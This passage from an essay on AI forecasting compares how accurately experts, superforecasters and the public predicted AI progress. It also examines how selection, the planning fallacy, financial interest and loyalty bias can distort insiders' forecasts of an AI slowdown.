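| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than "others" did, by fifty years or more. But closeness to AI research doesn't explain every difference in the table. Futurists, many of whom had never built an AI system, were as optimistic as the AGI researchers and much more optimistic than other AI researchers.

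The groups were also very small. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" and gave only percentages, but these are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which also reproduce his figures for the whole set. If those sizes are right, the date of 2101 comes from at most eight predictions, and one or two more optimists among the "others" could have moved it by decades. The predictions were also made over at least twelve years, so some forecasters had seen more progress than others.

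Other surveys give less reason to expect a large gap. According to AI Impacts, a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested that computer scientists and other academics held similar views. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, Asian and North American respondents differed from each other far more than the overall results differed from those of a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. Where researchers lived may have mattered more than which survey they answered.

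All of these forecasts are arrival dates, so they do not show whether the forecasters expect progress to stall. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2101 may expect steady progress until then, while someone who expects it in 2033 may expect an AI winter first. A late date is a reason to doubt bold promises, but it is not a prediction of when funding or capabilities will stop growing.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

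Comparing accuracy requires forecasts whose dates have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives reasons for and against expecting AI researchers to forecast well. In a long study of political forecasting, experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and AI may be harder to predict than politics because it depends on scientific breakthroughs. But computer hardware, solar energy and several areas of AI had improved at a steady rate, so experts could extend the trends. The average of many forecasts is also usually more accurate than one person's forecast.

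Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran early contests of this kind starting in 2021. Forecasters predicted how well AI systems would do on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Progress was much faster than they expected in both of the first two years.

Two summaries disagree about who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that forecasters recruited through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best. It also says that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Both could be right if the researchers were less accurate at first but improved faster, but the contests don't show which group was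 better.

A larger tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, provided clearer evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change or superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the AI specialists generally expected AI to reach certain capabilities somewhat sooner than the other participants did.

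By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
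| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Neither group thought any of these results more likely than not, but the experts were less surprised. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives the chance it would have put on the whole set if the results were unrelated:

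- Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002, or about 1 in 500
- Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000

By this calculation, the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. That exaggerates their advantage, because a language model that does well on one of the four tests tends to do well on the others. The four results are therefore closer to one or two pieces of evidence, and it is safer to say that the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to what happened.

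The experts' advantage in forecasting AI's rapid progress may have come partly from a general optimism about technology. In the same tournament, they also expected more from green technology than superforecasters did, but it progressed slowly and their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

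*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the full report, found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly at the third percentile.

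Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. These results fit the 2017 survey's reasons for optimism about expert forecasts, which were the steadiness of trends and the benefit of averaging. But extending a trend or averaging forecasts doesn't require much knowledge of AI.

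### Forecasting 2025 from close to the field

In a later survey, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. They were unusually optimistic about AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some professional or academic experience of AI was reported by 73%, though most of those had five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The starting values below include those of OpenAI's o3 model where it had been tested.

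| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

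These forecasts were much better than those of 2022, but they covered only a year, and the forecasters could already see how quickly the scores were rising. Even this optimistic group underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch thinks an outdated starting figure explains part of the error. However, many forecasters who gave reasons seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold.

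SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which they expected too much, and faulty problems in it may be part of the reason. Epoch AI doubted that such problems had held scores down to about 80%. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, and The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct answers.

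Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher forecasts for benchmarks than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate overall. Those with later timelines did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The survey had no comparable group of outsiders, so it can't show how much respondents' experience of AI helped their accuracy.

### Industry, academia and the public

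Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same people about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

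The experts generally expected faster progress than the public. For 2030, the median expert forecast a score of 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, compared with 50% for the median member of the public. The median expert also expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours, compared with the public's 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and, where they differed, tended to expect slower progress.

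Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the small gaps between these groups were rarely statistically significant. Industry staff did not systematically forecast faster progress than academics or policy specialists, so the results don't suggest that working on AI makes people more optimistic. Individuals differed much more than groups did. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

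The panel's agreement across professions does not extend to the heads of the leading AI companies, whose forecasts get the most attention. They have forecast human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, earlier than most of the panel expected. They differ from the rest of the industry more in their position than in their technical knowledge.

AI progress has already exceeded some of the panel's forecasts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, and the public's forecast was 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the harder Tier 4, so both forecasts look much too low, especially the public's.

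Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on its hardest problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

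The test behind this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was very small. A comment below the institute's post says that the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to two correct answers. The forecast was still too low, but luck could explain part of the gap. The institute compared the result only with the experts' median, so this comparison doesn't show whether superforecasters were closer.

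### When a low forecast amounts to a stall forecast

None of these people said that AI would stop improving, but anyone who expects much less progress than the recent trend would produce is in effect forecasting a slowdown. A low forecast is therefore a mild stall forecast, and we can measure how mild it is.

METR's time horizons provide an example. From 20 April to 11 May 2026 the panel forecast a stricter version of the measure, which requires a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The best published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching 8 hours would take log₂(8 / 1.5), or about 2.4, doublings. Dividing the months available by 2.4 gives the pace that a forecast implies:

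months per doubling = months until the forecast date / log₂(8 / 1.5)

The table applies this to the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, counting to the end of the forecast year.

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year the horizon reaches 8 hours | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 13 |
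| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 23 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 58 |

The UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the same measure had recently been doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace the horizon would reach 8 hours early in 2027, so all three groups were forecasting a marked slowdown. Even counting only to the start of 2030, the experts' median forecast implied 18 months per doubling. They expected most of the slowdown to come after 2026, since their forecast for the end of that year implied about seven months per doubling.

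The forecasts for 2026 soon looked low. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two medians.

The public has underestimated AI progress most consistently. Superforecasters were much more surprised than experts by the AI results of 2022 to 2025, but by the spring of 2026 they expected AI to complete longer tasks sooner than experts did. Among forecasters who assumed that AGI would arrive this century, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

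Superforecasters changed their minds more than experts or the public did between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Both times, the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved, which might be because superforecasters have good forecasting habits and little prior commitment.

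Experts on the panel also divided 100% between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. They gave the slow scenario 28% on average, but this should not count as their probability of a stall. Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, but the question asked which scenario panel members would choose in 2030 as the closest to reality. Someone could expect them to choose the slow scenario as the nearest of three imperfect descriptions without expecting a plateau. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out an error in how it had framed the question.

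### Five years without a stall

The AI forecasts in these tests resolved between 2022 and 2026, when AI kept improving. The groups that expected the most progress were bound to look more accurate, so the results can't separate forecasters who understood AI from those who were simply hopeful. Similar optimism about hydrogen and carbon capture led to inaccurate forecasts when those technologies fell short of expectations.

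Older surveys don't show whether researchers became more pessimistic before the bust of the late 1980s, because Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI for three decades after the 1972 poll. That poll came shortly before the funding cuts of the mid-1970s, but its question was about human-level AI, not funding. A researcher who expected human-level AI in 2030 could have been completely surprised when ARPA cut a grant in 1974.

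The median expert on the current panel expected annual private investment in AI to reach $260 billion by 2030, twice the 2024 figure, according to Murphy and colleagues. That implies growth of about 12% a year, which is slow by recent standards but far from an AI winter. If investment collapses before 2030, the median forecast will be wrong, and the panel's repeated surveys may show which group lowered its expectations first.

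The 2022 tournament will provide another test in 2030, because it asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. A stall in the next few years would therefore favour the superforecasters, who did worse than the experts on the AI questions that have already been resolved.

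## How can closeness to the work help or distort a forecast?

In recent surveys, people who work on AI gave much the same forecasts as other experts, while the public expected slower progress. In older collections of predictions, AI researchers' forecasts differed from everyone else's by decades. Such a gap may arise because insiders know something others don't, or because optimists are more likely to join the field. Planning a project in detail may also make insiders overlook what usually goes wrong, and they may keep quiet about their doubts to protect their salaries and friendships. Insiders deserve more trust if they know more, but less if they gain from sounding optimistic.

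### What insiders see first

Journals mostly publish experiments that worked, so outsiders hear little about the ones that failed. Drew McDermott complained about this in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He thought AI badly needed some carefully documented failures, and that several theses would have been better as accounts of what went wrong. People inside a laboratory know about its failures, see how good the new recruits are, and see results months before publication.

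Schank based his 1984 warning on this kind of knowledge, having noticed how little training the staff of corporate AI groups had. During the discussion, someone in the audience agreed, saying that much of the big money was going to companies that trained people with a book and a tutorial and still expected a lot from them. Someone else had visited large companies whose serious research programmes were turning out good products, and thought these would make up for the rest. Each was reporting what they had seen at only some of the companies.

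If insiders forecast better because they know more, their advantage should be largest when the relevant information is secret and shrink as it becomes public. The two correct forecasts since 2011, from Pesenti and from OpenAI's employees, fit this pattern.

### Who joins the field

Insiders could also be more optimistic than outsiders even if working in AI taught them nothing and never changed their minds. Suppose that many people consider a career in AI, and that their guesses of the years until it succeeds follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15. Only the most optimistic third join, which means everyone who expects success within about 33 years. The lowest third of a bell curve lies, on average, 1.09 standard deviations below the centre, so the average insider's guess is:

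40 − 1.09 × 15 ≈ 24 years

The two-thirds who stay out of the field average about 48 years. If published critics of AI come from the most pessimistic third, they average about 56. The averages for the field's members and these critics are then 33 years apart, although nobody has changed their mind.

This doesn't show who is right. If the true answer is 40 years, the insiders' forecast of 24 is 16 years too early, and the forecast of 48 from those who stayed out is eight years too late. If the true answer is 24, the insiders look far-sighted, but only because the people who joined happened to be right.

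AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this argument to real forecasts and adds that the effect should be stronger among AGI specialists, who have passed through two filters. In the example above, if the most optimistic third of insiders specialised in AGI, their forecasts would average about 14 years. It also notes that selection distorts a collection of forecasts only when some groups make more of them than others. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, and about 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded targeted them. AI Impacts concludes that published forecasts are probably too early by decades, but concedes that it is hard to rule out expertise as the reason for the gap.

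Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, tried to distinguish three explanations for AGI researchers' optimism. About 85% of AGI researchers in the collection were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. Grace reasoned that excessive optimism about their own projects might shrink all their estimates in proportion, perhaps by half. Selection would make their forecasts look like the early part of the other researchers' range. Greater knowledge might lead them to agree more closely with one another, or to avoid dates that informed people could rule out. But she found that all three explanations would produce similar graphs and roughly fitted the data.

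In the example, selection gives the insiders an average of 24 years and a standard deviation of about 8. If there were no selection, but working in the field made everyone cut their estimate by 41%, the average would also be 24 and the standard deviation about 9. A sample of thirteen AGI researchers is far too small to detect that difference in standard deviation.

A better test would be to question people before they join the field and again some years later. If optimists are more likely to choose the field, future AI researchers should already be more optimistic than other people when they apply for doctoral places, and rejected applicants should be about as optimistic as successful ones. If working in the field makes people optimistic, successful applicants should become more optimistic than rejected ones over time. Nobody seems to have followed AI researchers in this way.

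### The inside view and the planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects have run late. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) trace this optimism to the inside view, in which people treat their problem as unique, base the forecast on their plan, and neglect statistics on similar past cases.

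*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints their best-known example, a project that Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone on the team to write down how many more months they needed to finish a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken between seven and ten years. He also thought that this team was slightly below average. Nobody challenged his figures, but the team carried on and took about eight more years.

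The expert had known the statistics but did not use them until Kahneman asked. Everyone had written down an estimate separately, so they were probably not just trying to please one another. The inside view explains the mistaken estimates, but not why the team stopped discussing the forecast after hearing the figures. They did so because, as Kahneman and Lovallo put it, facing the facts can be "intolerably demoralizing".

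*The outside view*, a textbook chapter, says that the expert's lapse was not unusual. It describes a remedy called reference-class forecasting, which planners have used for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. The simplest version uses the average result of similar projects as the forecast for a new one.

An insider is often the best person to say how similar cases turned out, since someone who had never worked on a curriculum could not have supplied the expert's figures. The hard part is deciding which cases are similar. At the 1984 AAAI meeting, Ohlander compared AI to the Navy's computing projects, Chandrasekaran compared it to biotechnology, and the mathematician in the audience compared it to fields that had gone through busts. Another audience member mentioned airships, which had stopped mattering commercially, and television and the telephone, which took twenty to forty years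 to succeed. He asked which pattern AI would follow but made no forecast.

Machine translation was the closest comparison because it was a neighbouring field that had already been through a bust. Chandrasekaran considered the comparison but rejected it because he thought machine translation had rested on too few ideas. He may have been right that AI in 1984 had more ideas behind it, but an insider can nearly always find a reason why the worst precedent doesn't apply.

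People use the terms "inside view" and "outside view" in so many ways that some writers would rather drop them. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* cites a 2021 proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo to do so. In the narrow sense used here, the inside view can be tested by asking people for a forecast, then asking them how similar cases turned out, and then asking for the forecast again. If the inside view caused the optimism in the first forecast, the second should be more cautious, though someone whose salary depends on a hopeful answer has a reason not to change it.

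### Money and careers

Nobody has measured how financial interests affect forecasts of AI stagnation, but economists have measured their effect on stock analysts. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter organises the sale. The bank's analysts then advise investors on whether to buy the shares, while the bank hopes for more business from the company. An analyst who helps bring in such business can earn bonuses two to four times those of other analysts. A Morgan Stanley memo described a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

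Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They reasoned that underwriters' analysts might know more than others, because underwriters examine a company closely before they sell its shares. If so, share prices should jump more when these analysts recommend a company, and its shares should do better afterwards. If the analysts were biased, the opposite should happen.

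The table shows results for 195 "buy" recommendations. The figures compare the shares with those of companies of similar size.

| Period | Recommended by the underwriter's analysts | Recommended by other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.8% | +4.7% |
| Three days around it | +2.8% | +4.3% |
| Up to a year after it | −7.5% | +7.4% |

The underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, and those shares went on to do badly. The three-day gap is small enough to be chance, but the one-year gap probably isn't. Fourteen banks had recommended both their own clients and other banks' clients, and at 12 of them the recommendations of other banks' clients did better. If both kinds of advice had been equally good, that would have happened at 12 or more of the 14 banks less than 1% of the time. Because the same banks made both kinds of recommendation,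 differences in skill between banks can't explain the gap.

Michaely and Womack admitted that their data couldn't show whether the analysts were sincere. The analysts might have taken the inside view of their own clients, like parents who think their children are special. Selection might also explain the results, because a company is likely to hire the bank that thinks most highly of it. So they described the results to 26 finance professionals and asked whether conflict of interest or selection explained them better. Twenty-three chose conflict of interest, including ten of the 13 investment bankers, whose answer reflected badly on their own profession. These were only opinions, and the survey didn't offer the inside view as an option.

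Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, devised a sharper test of whether analysts believe their own optimistic advice. Analysts gain less from optimistic earnings forecasts than from optimistic share recommendations, because managers like to beat the forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should therefore be optimistic about both. But the more positive the recommendations of analysts at underwriting banks, the more pessimistic their earnings forecasts tended to be, which suggests that much of the optimism was deliberate. By this measure, more than half of all analysts slanted their advice, including many with no underwriting tie.

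The same test would work for AI. It would compare what people say when optimism benefits them with what the same people say when it doesn't, for example in a press interview and in an anonymous survey. Grace's finding that public statements are more hopeful than surveys suggests that incentives affect what people say, but the statements and survey answers came from different people, so selection could explain the gap. In November 2024, OpenAI employees privately described disappointing results while Altman denied that there was a wall. The company's private and public accounts seem to conflict, although the employees were talking about one model and Altman was talking about AI in general.

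Interests can also delay bad news without anyone saying anything false. O'Brien, McNichols and Lin found in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships* (2005) that analysts with banking ties were slower to downgrade a company and quicker to upgrade it. Analysts without ties were more likely to stop covering the company. AI insiders might therefore forecast a stall late, while outsiders might lose interest without forecasting anything, as the *New York Times* seems to have done after 1987.

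AI forecasting is only partly comparable to finance. Investors can check an analyst's advice within a year, while a promise about AI may take decades to fail, so exaggeration is safer in AI. But few AI researchers earn a bonus for a hopeful forecast, and in the 2025 panel, industry staff were no more optimistic than academics. The bias toward optimism may be concentrated among the people who raise the money.

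### Loyalty and criticism

Loyalty bias means withholding or softening doubts about a field because one belongs to it. The best-known evidence that AI researchers punished doubters comes from MIT in the 1960s. In Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, Hubert Dreyfus recalls that his colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who disagreed with Dreyfus, says in the same book that he made a point of eating with him because he disliked how the others behaved. Dreyfus was a critic of AI and Weizenbaum later became one, so neither man was neutral, but their accounts agree.

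Drew McDermott's 1976 paper is a counter-example. He was also at MIT, and he used SIGART's newsletter, which went to the whole field, to make fun of his colleagues' work. He suggested that researchers call a program something like "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. His career did not suffer, since he was a professor at Yale by the time he chaired the AAAI panel.

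McDermott was an insider and Dreyfus was not, but their messages and audiences also differed. McDermott told AI researchers how to do better work, while Dreyfus told RAND, which worked for the military, that much of the work could not succeed. Researchers may have tolerated McDermott because he was one of them, because he didn't threaten their funding, or because he was funny. His example shows that an insider could harshly criticize AI's methods, but not that he could safely have told funders to expect a stall.

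In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023), the historian Rosamund Powell studies how a threat to funding affected what researchers said. Powell describes a meeting of ten men, most of them AI researchers, that Donald Michie organised on Lake Como in June 1972. In April 1971, Michie had planned to discuss dangers such as unemployment and military uses, under the title "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". By the time they met, the title referred only to "social implications", and the outline gave benefits about as much room as risks.

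In between, Michie had learned that Lighthill's report was likely to move money away from his research. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Powell thinks the threat probably influenced the change, but she infers this mainly from the order of events. Michie tried to arrange another meeting on the subject in 1974, 1975 and 1976, which someone who only wanted to protect his budget would be unlikely to do.

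At the end of the meeting, the group signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree". Less than a year later, Michie published his view that primitive thinking systems were "not very far off". The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, but the first gave a reason to put off a debate about harm, while the second gave a reason to keep funding research. Loyalty to a field doesn't always make people exaggerate its progress, so judging an insider's forecast also requires knowing what question the insider was answering.

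Loyalty and money usually influence people in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate. The best people to study are those who have retired or moved to another field, since they no longer need grants but may still have friends in AI. If they speak more freely than before, money was probably holding them back, but if they are frank in anonymous surveys and still guarded in public, loyalty probably was.

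### The certainty trough

The biases discussed so far should grow steadily as people get closer to the work, but MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that confidence in a technology doesn't follow such a simple pattern. MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the accuracy of American nuclear missiles, found that the people who produced the knowledge about accuracy were often less sure of it than the people who relied on it. People who disliked the missile programme were the least sure of all. One was the Republican Barry Goldwater, who favoured bombers and questioned the missiles' accuracy when he ran for president in 1964. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts fairly high, dips into the trough for people one step away, and then rises again.

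The 1984 panel fits this pattern quite well. Drew McDermott spoke of unease among experienced researchers, while Ohlander, who funded research but didn't do it, made the session's most certain statement. Today the heads of AI companies, who direct the research but mostly don't do it themselves, expect human-level AI sooner than most experts on the 2025 panel.

John McDermott doesn't fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, because he built expert systems himself and was among the most confident people in the room. MacKenzie presented the trough as a schematic picture, not a measured curve, and its horizontal axis combines distance from the work with commitment to the technology. Goldwater, for example, was a general in the Air Force Reserve, so his preference for bombers set him apart more than his distance from the military did.

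One could test the idea in AI by asking builders, managers and users for a range of dates that they are 90% sure of. If the trough exists there, managers should give the narrowest ranges. Selection and financial interests should mainly lead insiders to give earlier dates, however wide their ranges are.

### Warnings that prevent what they describe

People close to the work can also change what they are forecasting. Drew McDermott said he was describing a worst case, an AI winter, so that researchers could prevent it. If they had succeeded, his warning would have looked like a false alarm.

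Suppose someone correctly estimates a 60% chance of a bust on ten occasions and warns people each time. If the warnings have no effect, about six busts will follow. If they halve the risk, there will be about three, and the forecaster will seem to have exaggerated, even though every estimate was right when it was made. Lighthill's forecast of lost funding may instead have helped cause the loss.

Anyone whose forecast fails can claim that the warning prevented the trouble, so the claim needs evidence that someone acted on the warning in time and that their action removed the cause. In 1984 few people acted. Ohlander doubted that much could be done and said that they were "riding the whirlwind". Several speakers agreed that industry needed people with a master's degree in AI, and Schank explained why the universities weren't training them. McDermott and colleagues record him saying that "everyone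 wants someone else to do it", and that he didn't want to do it either. The warning therefore had little chance of preventing the bust.

Employees who see a problem early can work on it, so a well-founded private forecast of a stall may never come true. For example, disappointing results inside OpenAI may have encouraged the company to put more effort into models like o1. The November 2024 reports of a slowdown could not have prevented one, because OpenAI had previewed o1 two months earlier.

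### Did the 1984 speakers forecast what suited them?

The table sets out what each speaker's interests would lead us to expect, and whether his forecast matched.

| Speaker | Interest | Forecast that would suit him | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron Ohlander | DARPA's AI budget | Government money is safe | Yes |
| John McDermott | His expert-system company | Customers will stay | Yes |
| Visitor from a Fortune 50 company | His company's AI group | Demand will hold | Yes |
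| B. Chandrasekaran | University research, no company | Research will prosper even if business shrinks | Yes |
| Roger Schank | A rival approach to AI, and a new software company | Trouble for expert systems, but not for small companies | Yes |
| Drew McDermott | Research grants | Unclear; he could gain by reassuring funders or by urging restraint | Can't tell |
| M. Mitchell Waldrop | Good relations with researchers | Unclear | Can't tell |
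| Mathematician in the audience | None evident | None | Can't tell |

All five forecasts that can be judged match the forecaster's interests. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easy to describe someone's interests to fit a forecast already known. Schank's interests, for example, could have fit either forecast. As a company founder he had reason to calm investors, and only his dislike of expert systems gave him a motive to warn of trouble.

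The speakers' exceptions are more revealing than their overall mood, because each speaker expected less trouble for his own kind of work. Ohlander expected trouble for companies but not for government programmes like his own, and Chandrasekaran expected it for business but not for research. Schank, who had just founded a start-up, worried about the AI groups in large companies but said that start-ups founded by AI people did "not present the same problem".

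Better information can't easily explain this, because it should have made the speakers most accurate about their own part of the field. But DARPA cut its AI work, and start-ups such as LMI failed. Ohlander and Schank forecast trouble for others better than for people in their own position, much like the banks that judged their rivals' clients better than their own.

Money isn't necessarily the explanation, though. Ohlander was equally optimistic about AI in the armed services, whose budgets he didn't run. John McDermott had put his career into a company that sold expert-system tools, so he probably believed what he said. Optimists may have been more likely to take such jobs.

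### Outsiders have biases too

An outsider doesn't depend on AI for a living, but may have another stake in the forecast. Goldwater doubted the missiles and wanted more money for bombers. A scientist in another field may hope to receive the grants that AI loses, and a researcher with a rival approach to AI has an even more direct interest.

Rivalry doesn't always spoil judgement. In Michaely and Womack's study, analysts who recommended the clients of competing banks gave much better advice than the underwriters' own analysts. But the study compared only "buy" recommendations, and a rival's bias would be more likely to show up in the companies it ignored or criticised. One way to test for bias is to compare a critic's forecasts about a rival approach with his forecasts about a subject where he wouldn't gain from failure. Brooks has done better on robots than on language models, but he also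 knows more about robots.

Selection affects critics as much as insiders. In the bell curve example, someone who expects AI to succeed in 40 years has little reason to write a book about it, and a publisher has little reason to buy one. Published critics therefore come mostly from the far end of the curve. Once critics are well known, they also have a reputation to protect, because editors and conference organisers invite them to express doubts. Dreyfus was still reissuing his book in 1992, though he may simply have thought events had proved him right.

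It helps if critics say in advance what would prove them wrong, as LeCun did with his example of an object on a moving table. But he remained just as doubtful about language models after they passed his test. He may have had other good reasons for doubt, but a critic who finds a new argument each time a prediction fails will never have to change his mind.

Outsiders also get much of their information from insiders, and can inherit the insiders' optimism. Investors had their own money at stake, but share prices still rose when underwriters' analysts recommended a client, and the gains did not last. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large investors allowed for the bias in analysts' advice, while small investors took it at face value.

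Reporters had another reason to miss a coming stall. Waldrop told the 1984 meeting that journalists and AI researchers cared about different issues. He thought reporters wrote about what interested their readers, and the people he had met at a seminar that week worried about losing their jobs and privacy and becoming cogs in a machine. Those fears would come true only if the technology worked. A reporter who relied on researchers for facts and wrote about the public's worries would have had little reason to ask whether AI was about to stall.
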